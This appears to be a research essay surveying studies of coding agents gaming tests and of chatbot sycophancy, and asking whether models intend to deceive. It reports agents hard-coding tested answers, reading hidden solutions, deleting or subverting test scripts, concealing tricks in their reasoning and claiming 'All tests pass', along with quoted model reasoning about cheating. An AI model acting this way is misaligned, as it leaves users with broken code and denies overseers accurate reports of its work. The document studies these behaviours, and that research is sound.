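*EvilGenie* measures test-gaming by commercial agents in a setting where gaming is easy. Its 154 problems come from the hard section of a programming-contest benchmark. Each agent had ten minutes and could read and edit everything in a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The main comparison covered three agents from 2025. The table gives the percentage of attempts in each category on the 145 problems whose tests were sound.

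| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Special-casing or reading the answers | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Altering the tests | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
| Deleting the test file | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Clear gaming was rare, even though the answers were in the same folder. Heuristic solutions are harder to classify. They use some real method but cut corners in ways the tests are unlikely to expose, for example by solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. *EvilGenie* treats these as undesirable but does not count them as gaming. Claude Code gamed 2 per cent of these problems by that definition, or 23 per cent if heuristic solutions are included.

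The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex special-cased or read the answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for reliable rates, but the direction of the results fits the earlier calculation, since an honest solution to such a problem has little chance of passing. Fault is also harder to assign here, because on some of these problems gaming the tests was practically the only way to pass.

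The benchmark compares three ways of detecting gaming. One runs the finished program on the hidden tests, another checks whether the agent edited the test files, and the third uses a language model to judge the code. Their results often differed. Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven of these as gaming, three as heuristics and four as honest failures, caused by slow code or a missed case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every hidden test. Checking for edited test files mostly caught Gemini CLI deleting the test script after its code had passed, and all of that code was correct.

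The AI judge did best. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But people fully reviewed only the solutions that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked some of the rest, so they could have missed gaming that none of the three methods caught. Contest programs are also short, and judging a change to a large codebase is probably harder.

### Gaming by current models

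*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) measures attempts to read the answer, not special-casing. Gui gave eight models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax families 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The agents could inspect the code but not change it. Gui had blocked internet access and removed later versions of the code, so there was no finished repair to find.

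Nearly every model searched for one anyway. They usually made an honest attempt first and, when it stalled, searched the project's history and then the rest of the machine. On the ten tasks from two of the projects, the two MiniMax models each searched on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code searched on one. That task was a fault in the build system, for which Gui considers such a search ordinary engineering. Gui counts a task if the model searched in at least one of three runs, so these counts do not show how often a model would search on a single run.

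Searching was also more common on harder tasks. No model searched on two of the simplest tasks, which were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label to a file format. Gui measures difficulty by how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. This measure picks out tasks at the edge of a model's ability, but a task that every model always failed would look easy.

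Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that contained the answers. Searching gained them nothing here, which suggests they learned the habit elsewhere, and the results from *Countdown-Code* make this explanation plausible. But Gui did not observe the models' training, and a stuck agent may search widely for other reasons.

Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline. The model searched only on the build-system task, and Gui concludes that early reports of gaming by Claude models do not hold for recent ones.

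That conclusion goes too far. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, tested the same model on a public benchmark where it had access to the internet and the projects' histories. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63 per cent of its successful repairs. When Jain blocked both sources, its score fell from 87.1 per cent to 73.0 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain's study comes from Cursor, which has its own coding model, but that model lost 20.7 points, so the comparison does not obviously favour the company.

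The two findings are compatible. Opus 4.8 may refrain from searching a sealed machine and still look up an answer on the web, especially if nobody has told it not to. Neither study shows how often it special-cases. *EvilGenie* comes closer to measuring that. In a comparison using the same basic software for every model, it found that gaming declined across successive Anthropic reasoning models, up to Opus 4.7, but it found no significant trend over time across all developers. *EvilGenie* also warns that better models may have moved their gaming to harder problems than the benchmark contains.

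### Who is harmed

The programmer who asked for `february_days` sees three passed tests and puts the function into a hotel's booking system. If she got the special-cased version, it gives the right answer from 2025 through 2027, but in 2028 the system has no 29 February. The hotel loses bookings, and guests find that they have no room. She relied on the function because the passed tests led her to believe it worked.

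Reading the code would have exposed this fake in seconds, but review becomes less reliable as programs grow. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now write more code than developers can review, which leaves tests as the main check. On their 30 tasks, they compared the shares of visible and hidden tests that each program passed. The largest gaps between the two grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

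Special-casing accounted for a minority of those gaps. More often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One database, for example, could join two tables and group results but could not do both in one query. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler.

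Ordinary bugs may therefore be the more common danger for the user, but special-casing makes the test results unreliable as well as the code. When an agent has honestly tried to solve a problem, each passed test is some reason to expect the program to work on similar inputs. The genuine compiler's 53 per cent on the visible tests was a fair guide to its 43 per cent on the hidden ones, but the user could not tell from the lookup table's 97 per cent how it would handle any other program.

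## Did the sycophantic model intend to mislead the user?

A user says that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and a chatbot agrees. The user is now more confident of something false. Saying that the chatbot *intended* to mislead the user is a claim about why it agreed, and the counterfactual test of intention is one way to check such claims for an AI system.

### The counterfactual test

Ward and colleagues start with a rough definition of intent. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it also guaranteed that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still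 want to light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway.

This version has trouble with people who act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants her friends to think well of her and wants a tax deduction. If only one of these were guaranteed without a donation, she might still donate for the other two. Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to a set of outcomes, and if the set passes, they count every outcome in it as intended. They also require that no smaller part of the set would pass. Without this minimality condition, every effect of an action would count as intended, because not acting is always as good if everything the action causes is guaranteed anyway. Even the newsletter that Alice receives for donating would count as one of her aims.

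The formal condition compares expected utilities, meaning how well each policy serves the agent's goals on average:

E[*U* | π] ≤ E[*U* | π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it in settings *W*]

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π′ is one it could have followed instead, *U* is its utility, *Y* is a set of outcomes and *W* is the set of situations in which those outcomes are guaranteed. The agent intended the outcomes in *Y* if the condition holds and would no longer hold if anything were removed from *Y* or *W*. The situations in *W* matter because some outcomes would have happened anyway. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that earns utility when the user watches. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender does not intend that viewing. By the same reasoning, a chatbot does not intend the approval of a user who would approve of any answer.

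Nobody can read a chatbot's utility function, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version. An observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If so, the agent intended the outcome, subject to the same minimality condition. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always adapts optimally to changed circumstances and breaks ties in favour of the alternative action. The tie rule matters because the guarantee may make the alternative only as good as the original action. An agent with no reason to prefer either might carry on as before, and the behavioural test would then miss its intention.

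### What the test found in GPT-4

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4 by adding sentences to prompts. In one example, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to make the user seek medical help.

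They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so it had not intended "apple". In another version, they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys until the user said "monkey", then moved on to bananas. The test therefore identifies intended means as well as ends.

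In the last example, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading leads to the odd conclusion that it had translated the text *in order to* teach him to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him anything about C-4. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the verdict could be right. Either way, the added sentence gave the model new information as well as guaranteeing an outcome. Any test of sycophancy by prompting has the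 same problem. For example, a user who writes "I'll be happy whatever you say" promises approval but also hints that she can take bad news.

### Two routes to approval

Suppose a chatbot's utility is the user's approval, which is 1 if the chatbot agrees with a false claim and 0.5 if it corrects the claim. If approval were fixed at 1 either way, correcting would be just as good as agreeing, so the chatbot intended the approval.

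Approval harms nobody, however. What matters is whether the chatbot also intended the user to go on believing something false, and that depends on why she approves. In one causal graph, being agreed with is what pleases her:

- agreement → feeling supported → approval
- agreement → false belief

In the other, she approves because she doesn't find out that she is wrong:

- agreement → false belief → approval

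Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of causes runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In the first graph, the false belief is on a side branch, so it is a side effect. In the second, it is on the chain and, with these numbers, is a means. One way to tell the graphs apart is to imagine that a friend tells the user the truth just before she rates the answer. She would still give it full marks in the first graph but not in the second.

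Real approval probably depends on both feeling supported and keeping the false belief. Suppose feeling supported adds 0.2 to the approval a correction would earn, and keeping the false belief adds 0.3. Agreeing always earns 1, and the table shows what a correction would earn if someone guaranteed the outcome in the left column.

| Guaranteed outcome | Only support pleases | Only the hidden error pleases | Both please |
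|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| User feels supported | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| User keeps the false belief | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both outcomes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, neither support nor the false belief is enough alone, but the two together are. The chatbot therefore intended both, just as Alice had several reasons for giving to charity. So a chatbot can intend to mislead even when the user's error is only part of what brings the approval. In the first column, the two together are also enough, but support alone is too, so the minimality condition excludes the false belief.

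Harm that comes after the rating is different. Suppose the user is in the wrong in a quarrel with a friend, the chatbot takes her side, and she never apologises. Her friend is hurt only after she has rated the answer, so the hurt does not affect the rating. Even if the friend were certain to be hurt anyway, correcting the user would earn the chatbot no more reward, so it did not intend the hurt on either graph.

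These verdicts use a narrow sense of intention, close to purpose in the Model Penal Code. Ward and colleagues also summarise the legal scholar Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent suited to algorithms. Ashton counts an almost certain side effect as *indirectly* intended, such as the deaths of the people on board when someone bombs an aeroplane for the insurance money. On that wider definition, a chatbot that foresaw that the user would almost certainly form the false belief would have intended it on both graphs.

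### Does the model know that the user is wrong?

Human raters who prefer answers that support the user even when they know she is wrong would fit the first graph, and raters who share her misconception would fit the second.

Intention depends on what the agent believes about the world, which can be wrong or incomplete. Ward and colleagues borrow an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, a chatbot that takes the user's claim to be true cannot intend to leave her with a *false* belief.

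Researchers try to rule out ignorance by testing models only on questions the models can answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. It then counts an answer as overturned if at least one stated wrong opinion makes the model change it. In all three models tested, exchanges of several rounds overturned more answers than a single round did.

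Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for internal signs that models register the error. They used simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual questions, and kept only the items the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A user then made either a true claim or a false one, such as 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity when its answer echoed a false claim and when it did not. They took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for sycophantic agreement, and found a direction for genuine agreement in the same way.

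In the network's early layers the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement ranked a sycophantic answer above a randomly chosen answer of another kind more than 97 per cent of the time. Adding that direction to the model's activity made it echo more false claims but barely changed how often it agreed with true ones.

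So the model's internal activity distinguishes agreeing with a falsehood from agreeing with a truth, even though the two answers can look the same. But without this interference, the model almost never agreed with a false claim on these questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can register the error, but not that it does so when it agrees with a false claim without interference. The distinction may also be less clear in other cases. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used a similar method and found a direction that captured agreement in general. Under a neutral prompt, steering with it also reduced agreement with correct statements of hard fact by 30 per cent.

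In that study, sycophantic agreement also varied greatly with the tone of the prompt, from 93 per cent under a casual framing to 5 per cent under a neutral one and 2 per cent under an expert one. The model could avoid the error under other framings, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. A model seeking approval might behave this way if casual users cared more about agreement, but so might one that had only learned that casual conversations tend to be agreeable.

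### Seeking approval or avoiding conflict

Even a model that knows the user is wrong may agree for some reason other than to win approval. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) distinguish agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval and agreeing to avoid conflict. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model from Google, in 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral prompt and three prompts that gave it a warm, an ingratiating or a conflict-avoiding personality. For each situation, they subtracted the model's internal activity under the neutral prompt from its activity under each personality, to isolate what the personality added.

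A simple classifier could tell the three personalities apart perfectly from this activity from layer 14 onwards. GPT-4o mini, judging from the text, was much less accurate and picked the right one of five possible conditions 57.8 per cent of the time. It recognised 72 per cent of the ingratiating answers but only 18.7 per cent of the conflict-avoiding ones, slightly below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

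The researchers then asked which personality the neutral model most resembled. The answer depended on where they looked:

| Closest match to the neutral model | Internal activity (layer 18) | Text of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-avoiding | 84.7% | 20.8% |
| Warm | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Ingratiating | 6.8% | 54.2% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback may have made the model avoid conflict by default, and they challenge the common view that sycophancy is mainly approval-seeking. If they are right, the counterfactual test should guarantee a peaceful conversation. The user's false belief would probably still be a side effect, because hearing the correction is what would start an argument. If she learned the truth from someone else an hour later, the chatbot would still have avoided the argument.

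But the evidence for this default is weak. The comparison allowed only three matches, so one had to come out closest even if the neutral model was using none of the three. A cautious personality may also just sound most like an ordinary assistant. Conflict avoidance was also the hardest mode to reproduce. Injecting its main directions into the neutral model recovered 40 per cent of the change in behaviour, compared with 98 per cent for ingratiation.

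Different instructions unsurprisingly leave different traces inside a model, so Jain and colleagues removed the personality prompts and let the situations alone create the pressure. A classifier still separated the modes with 96.7 per cent accuracy, but they acknowledge that it may have picked up regularities in the wording of the situations. They studied only one model and describe the names of the modes as convenient labels, not as evidence that the model feels warmth or fear.

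### Treating the user's word as evidence

A model might also agree because it takes the user's claim as a reason to change its answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue this for factual questions. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly, added a claim for a plausible wrong answer to each question, and varied who made the claim.

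Claims from experts, textbooks and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than claims from the user did. Claims from other sources should have had little effect if the models changed their answers only to please the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's.

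The models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than one from a friend or a stranger. A friend's guess is about as good as the user's own, so the strength of the evidence does not explain the difference. The models seem to defer somewhat to the user in particular, whether or not the aim is approval.

The researchers also found that resistance to users went along with resistance to better evidence. Half the suggestions in this comparison were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's 27 per cent of the time. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic partly because it changes its answers less often, whoever makes the suggestion.

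Shapira, Cheng and Orgad looked for a shared mechanism in two small open models. In each, they found the 1,000 internal weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers while mattering little for other tasks, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources. When the researchers selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent, so the mechanisms for sycophancy and for accepting reliable claims are related but not identical.

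If this account is right, a chatbot that agrees with a false claim was trying to give the right answer but trusted a poor source, which is something like the honest mistake in the leap-year function. It would have given the same answer even if approval were guaranteed whatever it said, so it intended neither the approval nor the false belief.

Preference training, which rewards approval, may be why the model gives a user's word too much weight. But the origin of a habit can differ from its current purpose. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they don't eat cake in order to survive.

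The account also covers only factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism leads models to praise excessively or endorse someone's conduct in a quarrel. They also do not show whether a model that has agreed with a user's false claim still represents the claim internally as false. If it does, as the work on internal directions suggests it could, "honest mistake" would be too generous a description.

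### What happens when approval is not at stake?

The most direct experiment would be to guarantee the user's approval and see whether the model stops agreeing. A brief search found no study that does this. The closest is another part of the work by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, who told a model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

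The models had not simply ignored the instructions. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer. To see whether the models could use that information, the researchers also added a side task in which one option earned points only if the user received the response.

This counts against approval-seeking, because agreement cannot win approval from a user who never sees it. But this evidence is limited, because the experiment removes the audience instead of guaranteeing its approval. The models in both conditions were also told that only factual correctness would affect their score, so approval was not supposed to matter even when the user was watching. And a model trained to please might keep agreeing out of habit in a situation it had rarely met. Under the behavioural test, unchanged behaviour is a sign that there was no intention, but that inference is safe only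 for an agent that adapts well.

In a better experiment, researchers might tell the model that the user has already submitted a top rating and cannot change it. To separate the two causal graphs, they could also tell it that the user will ignore the answer and keep her belief. If this made the model more willing to correct her, that would suggest that it had been aiming partly to preserve her belief. Researchers would have to vary the wording widely because, as with the translation request, the model might be reacting to what a sentence reveals about the user.

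### A model that cannot separate honesty from disagreement

*Epistemic Traps* describes an agent that wants approval but misunderstands how to get it. The agent can agree or be honest, and it assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, honesty wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a world in which people like both.

The agent chooses the value of θ that best fits its experience, which works out as

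θ* = *s* · *p*_S + (1 − *s*) · (1 − *p*_H)

where *s* is the share of the time it agrees, and *p*_S and *p*_H are the true chances that agreement and honesty win approval. It agrees whenever θ* is above one half. Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent of the time. An agent that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval and concludes that honesty would earn only 40 per cent, so it never finds out that honesty would serve it better. With these numbers, an agent that agrees more than three-quarters of the time stays sycophantic, and one that agrees less often becomes honest. Honesty is the only stable result when it wins approval more than half the time *and* agreement wins it less than half the time.

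The researchers tested these predictions on six families of models by showing each model a running record of its recent choices and rewards. The models reliably settled on honesty only where the theory predicted it. When both actions usually earned rewards, some runs became stuck in sycophancy, and when both usually failed, the models tended to switch back and forth. These results fit the theory, but models that simply repeated whatever was just rewarded and switched after a failure would behave similarly. The researchers did not retrain the models, so the experiment does not show that ordinary preference training gives them this flawed picture.

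The agent in this theory intends to win approval, because if approval were guaranteed, honesty would be just as good. This holds even though the agent is mistaken about how to win approval. But its picture of the world contains only actions and approval, not the user's beliefs, so it cannot intend the user to believe something false, even if that false belief is what actually keeps the user happy.

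Little evidence suggests that sycophantic models intend to mislead people about facts. Some models can detect that a claim is false, but preference training still pushes them to agree with it. No experiment discussed here shows a model agreeing in order to keep the user mistaken. The question is more open for flattery and advice about quarrels, because the best evidence for an innocent explanation does not cover them.

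### Can a language model intend anything?

Some researchers would reject the question. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that "sycophant" came to mean, in ancient Athens, someone who made false accusations for personal advantage. The word implies calculated insincerity by a person with something to gain. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the models' answers as sycophantic. They recommend more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", where researchers have not measured this. Ward and colleagues cite a similar warning from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan against saying that language models "believe", "know" or "intend" things.

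The objection to the word "sycophancy" is easier to answer than the objection to intention, because sycophancy can be defined without mentioning a motive. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines it by what is lost when a model agrees. A model can fit such a definition without wanting anything, so evidence that it is sycophantic in this sense is not evidence that it intended to please or mislead anybody.

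Ward and colleagues defend a functional notion of intention, which depends on how a system's behaviour responds to outcomes and makes no claim about what, if anything, the system experiences. Its main advantage is that developers can test for intention and use the result to choose a fix. If a chatbot agrees with users to win approval, changing what earns approval should help. If it agrees because it gives their claims too much weight, developers need to train it to weigh evidence better, since making it less agreeable could leave it unable to accept a valid correction.

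This notion may attribute intention too readily, though. A thermostat turns off the heating when something else warms the room, so by the behavioural test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, but they reply that it becomes more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, and they argue that GPT-4 fits it approximately. They also concede that it is unclear how far language models use a causal picture of the world in this way. A model that is sycophantic in casual conversation but almost never in formal conversation may be closer to a collection of habits than to an agent with a consistent aim.

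The functional notion of intention is probably enough for predicting and correcting a model's behaviour, because a developer can work out what will stop the sycophancy without knowing whether the model has an inner life. It may not be enough for blame, which usually requires someone who could understand that misleading people is wrong.

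## Did the coding agent intend to fake a solution?

The agent that special-cased `february_days` made three tests pass. It also produced code that fails on other years, led the programmer to believe the task was done, and in 2028 caused a hotel to lose its bookings for 29 February. "Intending to fake a solution" could refer to any of these outcomes, and the counterfactual test gives different results for them.

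### Four outcomes of special-casing

Suppose again that special-casing passes the tests 95 per cent of the time and an honest attempt 30 per cent, and that the agent's utility is its reward. In one setup, a script gives a reward of 1 whenever the tests pass. In the other, the programmer gives a reward of 1 if she believes the task is done, and she believes this whenever the tests pass. The average reward for special-casing is 0.95 in both setups. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt if someone fixed one outcome in advance to happen exactly as often as special-casing would have caused it.

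| Outcome fixed in advance | A script sets the reward | The programmer's belief sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The tests pass | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The code fails on other inputs | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The programmer believes the task is done | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| The hotel loses bookings | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The agent intended an outcome if holding that outcome fixed would make an honest attempt as good as special-casing, so the figure to look for is 0.95. By that standard, the agent intended to pass under both arrangements. The failure on other years is a side effect, because the reward would have been the same if the list of three years had been right for every year. The hotel's loss is also a side effect, because it comes years after the reward.

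The programmer's belief is a means to the reward only when the reward depends on it. When a script sets the reward, her belief can't change the score, so it is a side effect. In training, there may be no programmer at all.

Sometimes the reviewer is another model, like the Qwen Team's monitor. The agent needs the monitor to accept the code, and the programmer's belief is still a side effect. Suppose the agent adds a false comment to its list of years, stating that the function applies the calendar rule. If the monitor were certain to approve the code, the comment would serve no purpose. So an agent that added it to get the reward intended to mislead the monitor.

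These verdicts assume that the agent is pursuing its reward. An agent that had instead learned to finish quickly might special-case the tests even when it was certain to pass, and then it would not have intended to pass by doing so. A researcher could check by telling an agent that its work will count as passed whatever it writes, and seeing whether it then attempts a general solution.

### When winning honestly gets harder

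The closest study to that experiment uses games instead of code. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models word games and puzzles, along with a folder of files in which they had planted ways to cheat. Some folders contained the solution, and others contained the game's code with a deliberate bug. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the bug filled out any shorter guess with letters from the secret word. Software recorded every use of a planted cheat, so nobody had to judge what counted as cheating.

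In most combinations of model and game, the five models in this part of the study cheated more often as the game became harder. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. Models cheated less when the solution file was harder to find.

The easier a game is to win honestly, the closer it comes to one in which winning is guaranteed. If models cheat less in easy games, that suggests they cheat in order to win rather than open the files merely out of curiosity. But raising the stakes barely changed how often models cheated, even when a model was told that its existence depended on winning. Claude and Gemini cheated less under greater pressure, which is the opposite of what we should expect if they cheated in order to win.

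### Did the models know they were cheating?

Roth and colleagues also ask whether these cheats are deliberate, and they give two kinds of evidence for intent. The first is the models' written reasoning. In Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that forbids placing a larger disk on a smaller one, OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could "cheat by making direct moves, ignoring the rules temporarily". Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the game allowed such moves, called this a bug and used it to finish sooner. Gemini 3.1 Pro once refused to use the short-guess trick in Wordle because it broke the rules, then looked for where the game stored the secret word.

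The other evidence is that the models repeated the behavior. The researchers had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of the earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the solution file, but one that had used it once almost always used it again. The repeated use is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't show much more than that, because language models tend to continue patterns already in their context, and such a habit would produce the same behavior.

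Roth and colleagues accept that they cannot always tell whether a cheat was intentional, since a weak model might trigger a bug without noticing. Their standard prompts also gave the models access to the files without saying which ones they were allowed to read. When the prompts explicitly forbade cheating, all five models cheated less, but some cheating continued. Some of the original cheating may therefore have happened because the models took the lack of a rule as permission, but that does not excuse the cheating that continued under the ban.

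Coding agents had behaved this way before. According to Roth and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in June 2025 that o3 gamed 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. In the games, o3 cheated in 16 per cent of runs on average and the later GPT-5.4 in 8.5 per cent, though the tasks differ too much from METR's to compare the results. A rate of cheating also does not show what a model knew.

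A more informative test is to tell a model not to take shortcuts and see how its answers change. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried this on difficult mathematics problems, where the shortcut is to guess an answer or search for it numerically instead of deriving it. When their strongest instruction discouraged shortcuts and allowed the model to decline to answer, correct answers reached by a shortcut fell from 9.4 to 2.1 per cent of problems. Correct answers with a proper derivation fell proportionally less, from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. The model declined to answer 27.3 per cent of problems, up from zero.

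The model could evidently tell many of its shortcuts from real derivations, and without the instruction it presented both as answers. The exact figures are less certain because AI judges classified the solutions, and in a separate check the judges missed about four in ten of the shortcuts that human experts had found.

### What awareness proves

An agent can foresee a harm without aiming at it, as Strategic Bomber does. If a coding agent recognises that its list of years is a cheat, it foresees that the programmer will get something she doesn't want. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this foresight is closer to knowledge than to purpose.

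Awareness does rule out an honest mistake, such as forgetting the rule about years divisible by 400 and believing the task is solved. An agent that knows it has not solved the task and writes the list anyway has chosen the list as a way to pass.

It can be hard to tell from the code alone whether an agent meant to fake a solution or misread the instructions. *TestJack* describes a task in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to change how the Internet Archive's Open Library handles users' notes when two records clash. The program was supposed to count the clashes. The agent's version reported one failure however many there were, and it passed because the test contained exactly one clash. This looks like special-casing, but the instructions could also explain it. They described the example as recording "one failure", and a reader could take their other wording to mean that a single clash should cancel the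 whole update. *TestJack* classes the code as gaming because of what it does, and makes no claim about what the model intended.

Leaving out a requirement doesn't prove that the agent was unaware of it either. *TestJack* points out that an agent may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, because test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour.

### Disclosing a shortcut or claiming success

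Suppose one agent hands over the list of years with the message "I hard-coded the three tested years and have not implemented the rule," and another hands over the same list with the message "All tests pass." Both agents intended to pass the tests, and their code is equally bad. The second message is true, but it misleads the programmer into thinking the agent implemented the rule. A programmer who receives the first message has no false belief about the code, so she can ask for something better or write the rule herself.

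Whether the second agent intended to mislead depends on what the message was for. If nobody scores the message, an honest one would have served the agent just as well, so the misleading one is probably a habit of phrasing. If the programmer rates the work after reading the message, an honest one would lose the agent its reward, and the misleading one becomes a means of getting it. By the same reasoning, an agent that admits to a shortcut even though doing so lowers its reward gives good evidence that it was not trying to deceive anyone.

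Some agents openly describe their shortcuts. *TestJack* reports on an agent that had to compress data for a test that checked only whether the result was smaller than a comparison version. The agent's code truncated the compressed data, which made it unreadable, and a comment beside the code said "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". A model in the study by Ren and colleagues wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer.

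These remarks count against deliberate concealment, but a comment buried in a large change is a poor substitute for telling the user. No study discussed here measures how often agents tell users that they have special-cased a solution. Measuring this would be more useful than collecting further examples of what agents write while working, because the user is most likely to read and rely on the final message.

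### How far to trust written reasoning

A model may game a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on programming-contest problems, using a testing procedure that was easy to subvert. For example, a program could end the test run early and signal success, or add a settings file that reported failures as passes. The models had read documents about the testing software beforehand, and all four learned to game the tests, although their instructions did not mention gaming.

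The researchers then used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each model's written reasoning disclosed what its code did. For the two Qwen models, the reasoning hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30 per cent of confirmed cheats. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the figure was close to 100 per cent, usually because the reasoning did not mention the trick.

The reward depended only on the test result and the format of the reasoning, so the models gained nothing by hiding the trick. The counterfactual test therefore gives no reason to say that they hid it in order to deceive, even though the behavior sounds like deceit. The result does show that reasoning with no sign of cheating is weak evidence that the code is a real solution.

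In a second experiment by Hu and colleagues, the models' instructions described the tricks and, in some versions, prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced gaming but did not prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised the tricks. When the researchers then questioned one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it still identified the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as *preventing* reward hacking.

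The model had therefore kept the relevant knowledge but misapplied it to its own conduct. It may have learned to misdescribe the trick without trying to lie. Its correct answers when asked also don't show that it used this knowledge when it wrote the code.

Agents can also pick up tricks from other agents. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs from a Qwen model that had learned to use the settings file. Claude Opus 4.7 then gamed the tests in 84.9 per cent of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 in almost none. The researchers also set up chains in which each agent worked from the previous agent's code. When Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on the trick of ending the test run early, the justifications in the code became more frequent and more persuasive. An agent late in such a chain might mistake the trick for a normal part of the testing setup. It would still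 intend to pass the tests, but it wouldn't know that its method was wrong.

*TestJack* sensibly instructs the auditing model to treat transcripts as "supporting only, never primary" evidence of intent. Relevant signs in a transcript include the agent reading the test files and then writing matching values, or failing repeatedly and then suddenly adding a special case. The main evidence must come from the code and from running it on new tests. If no transcript survives, the auditor must record that this evidence is unavailable and not guess at intent.

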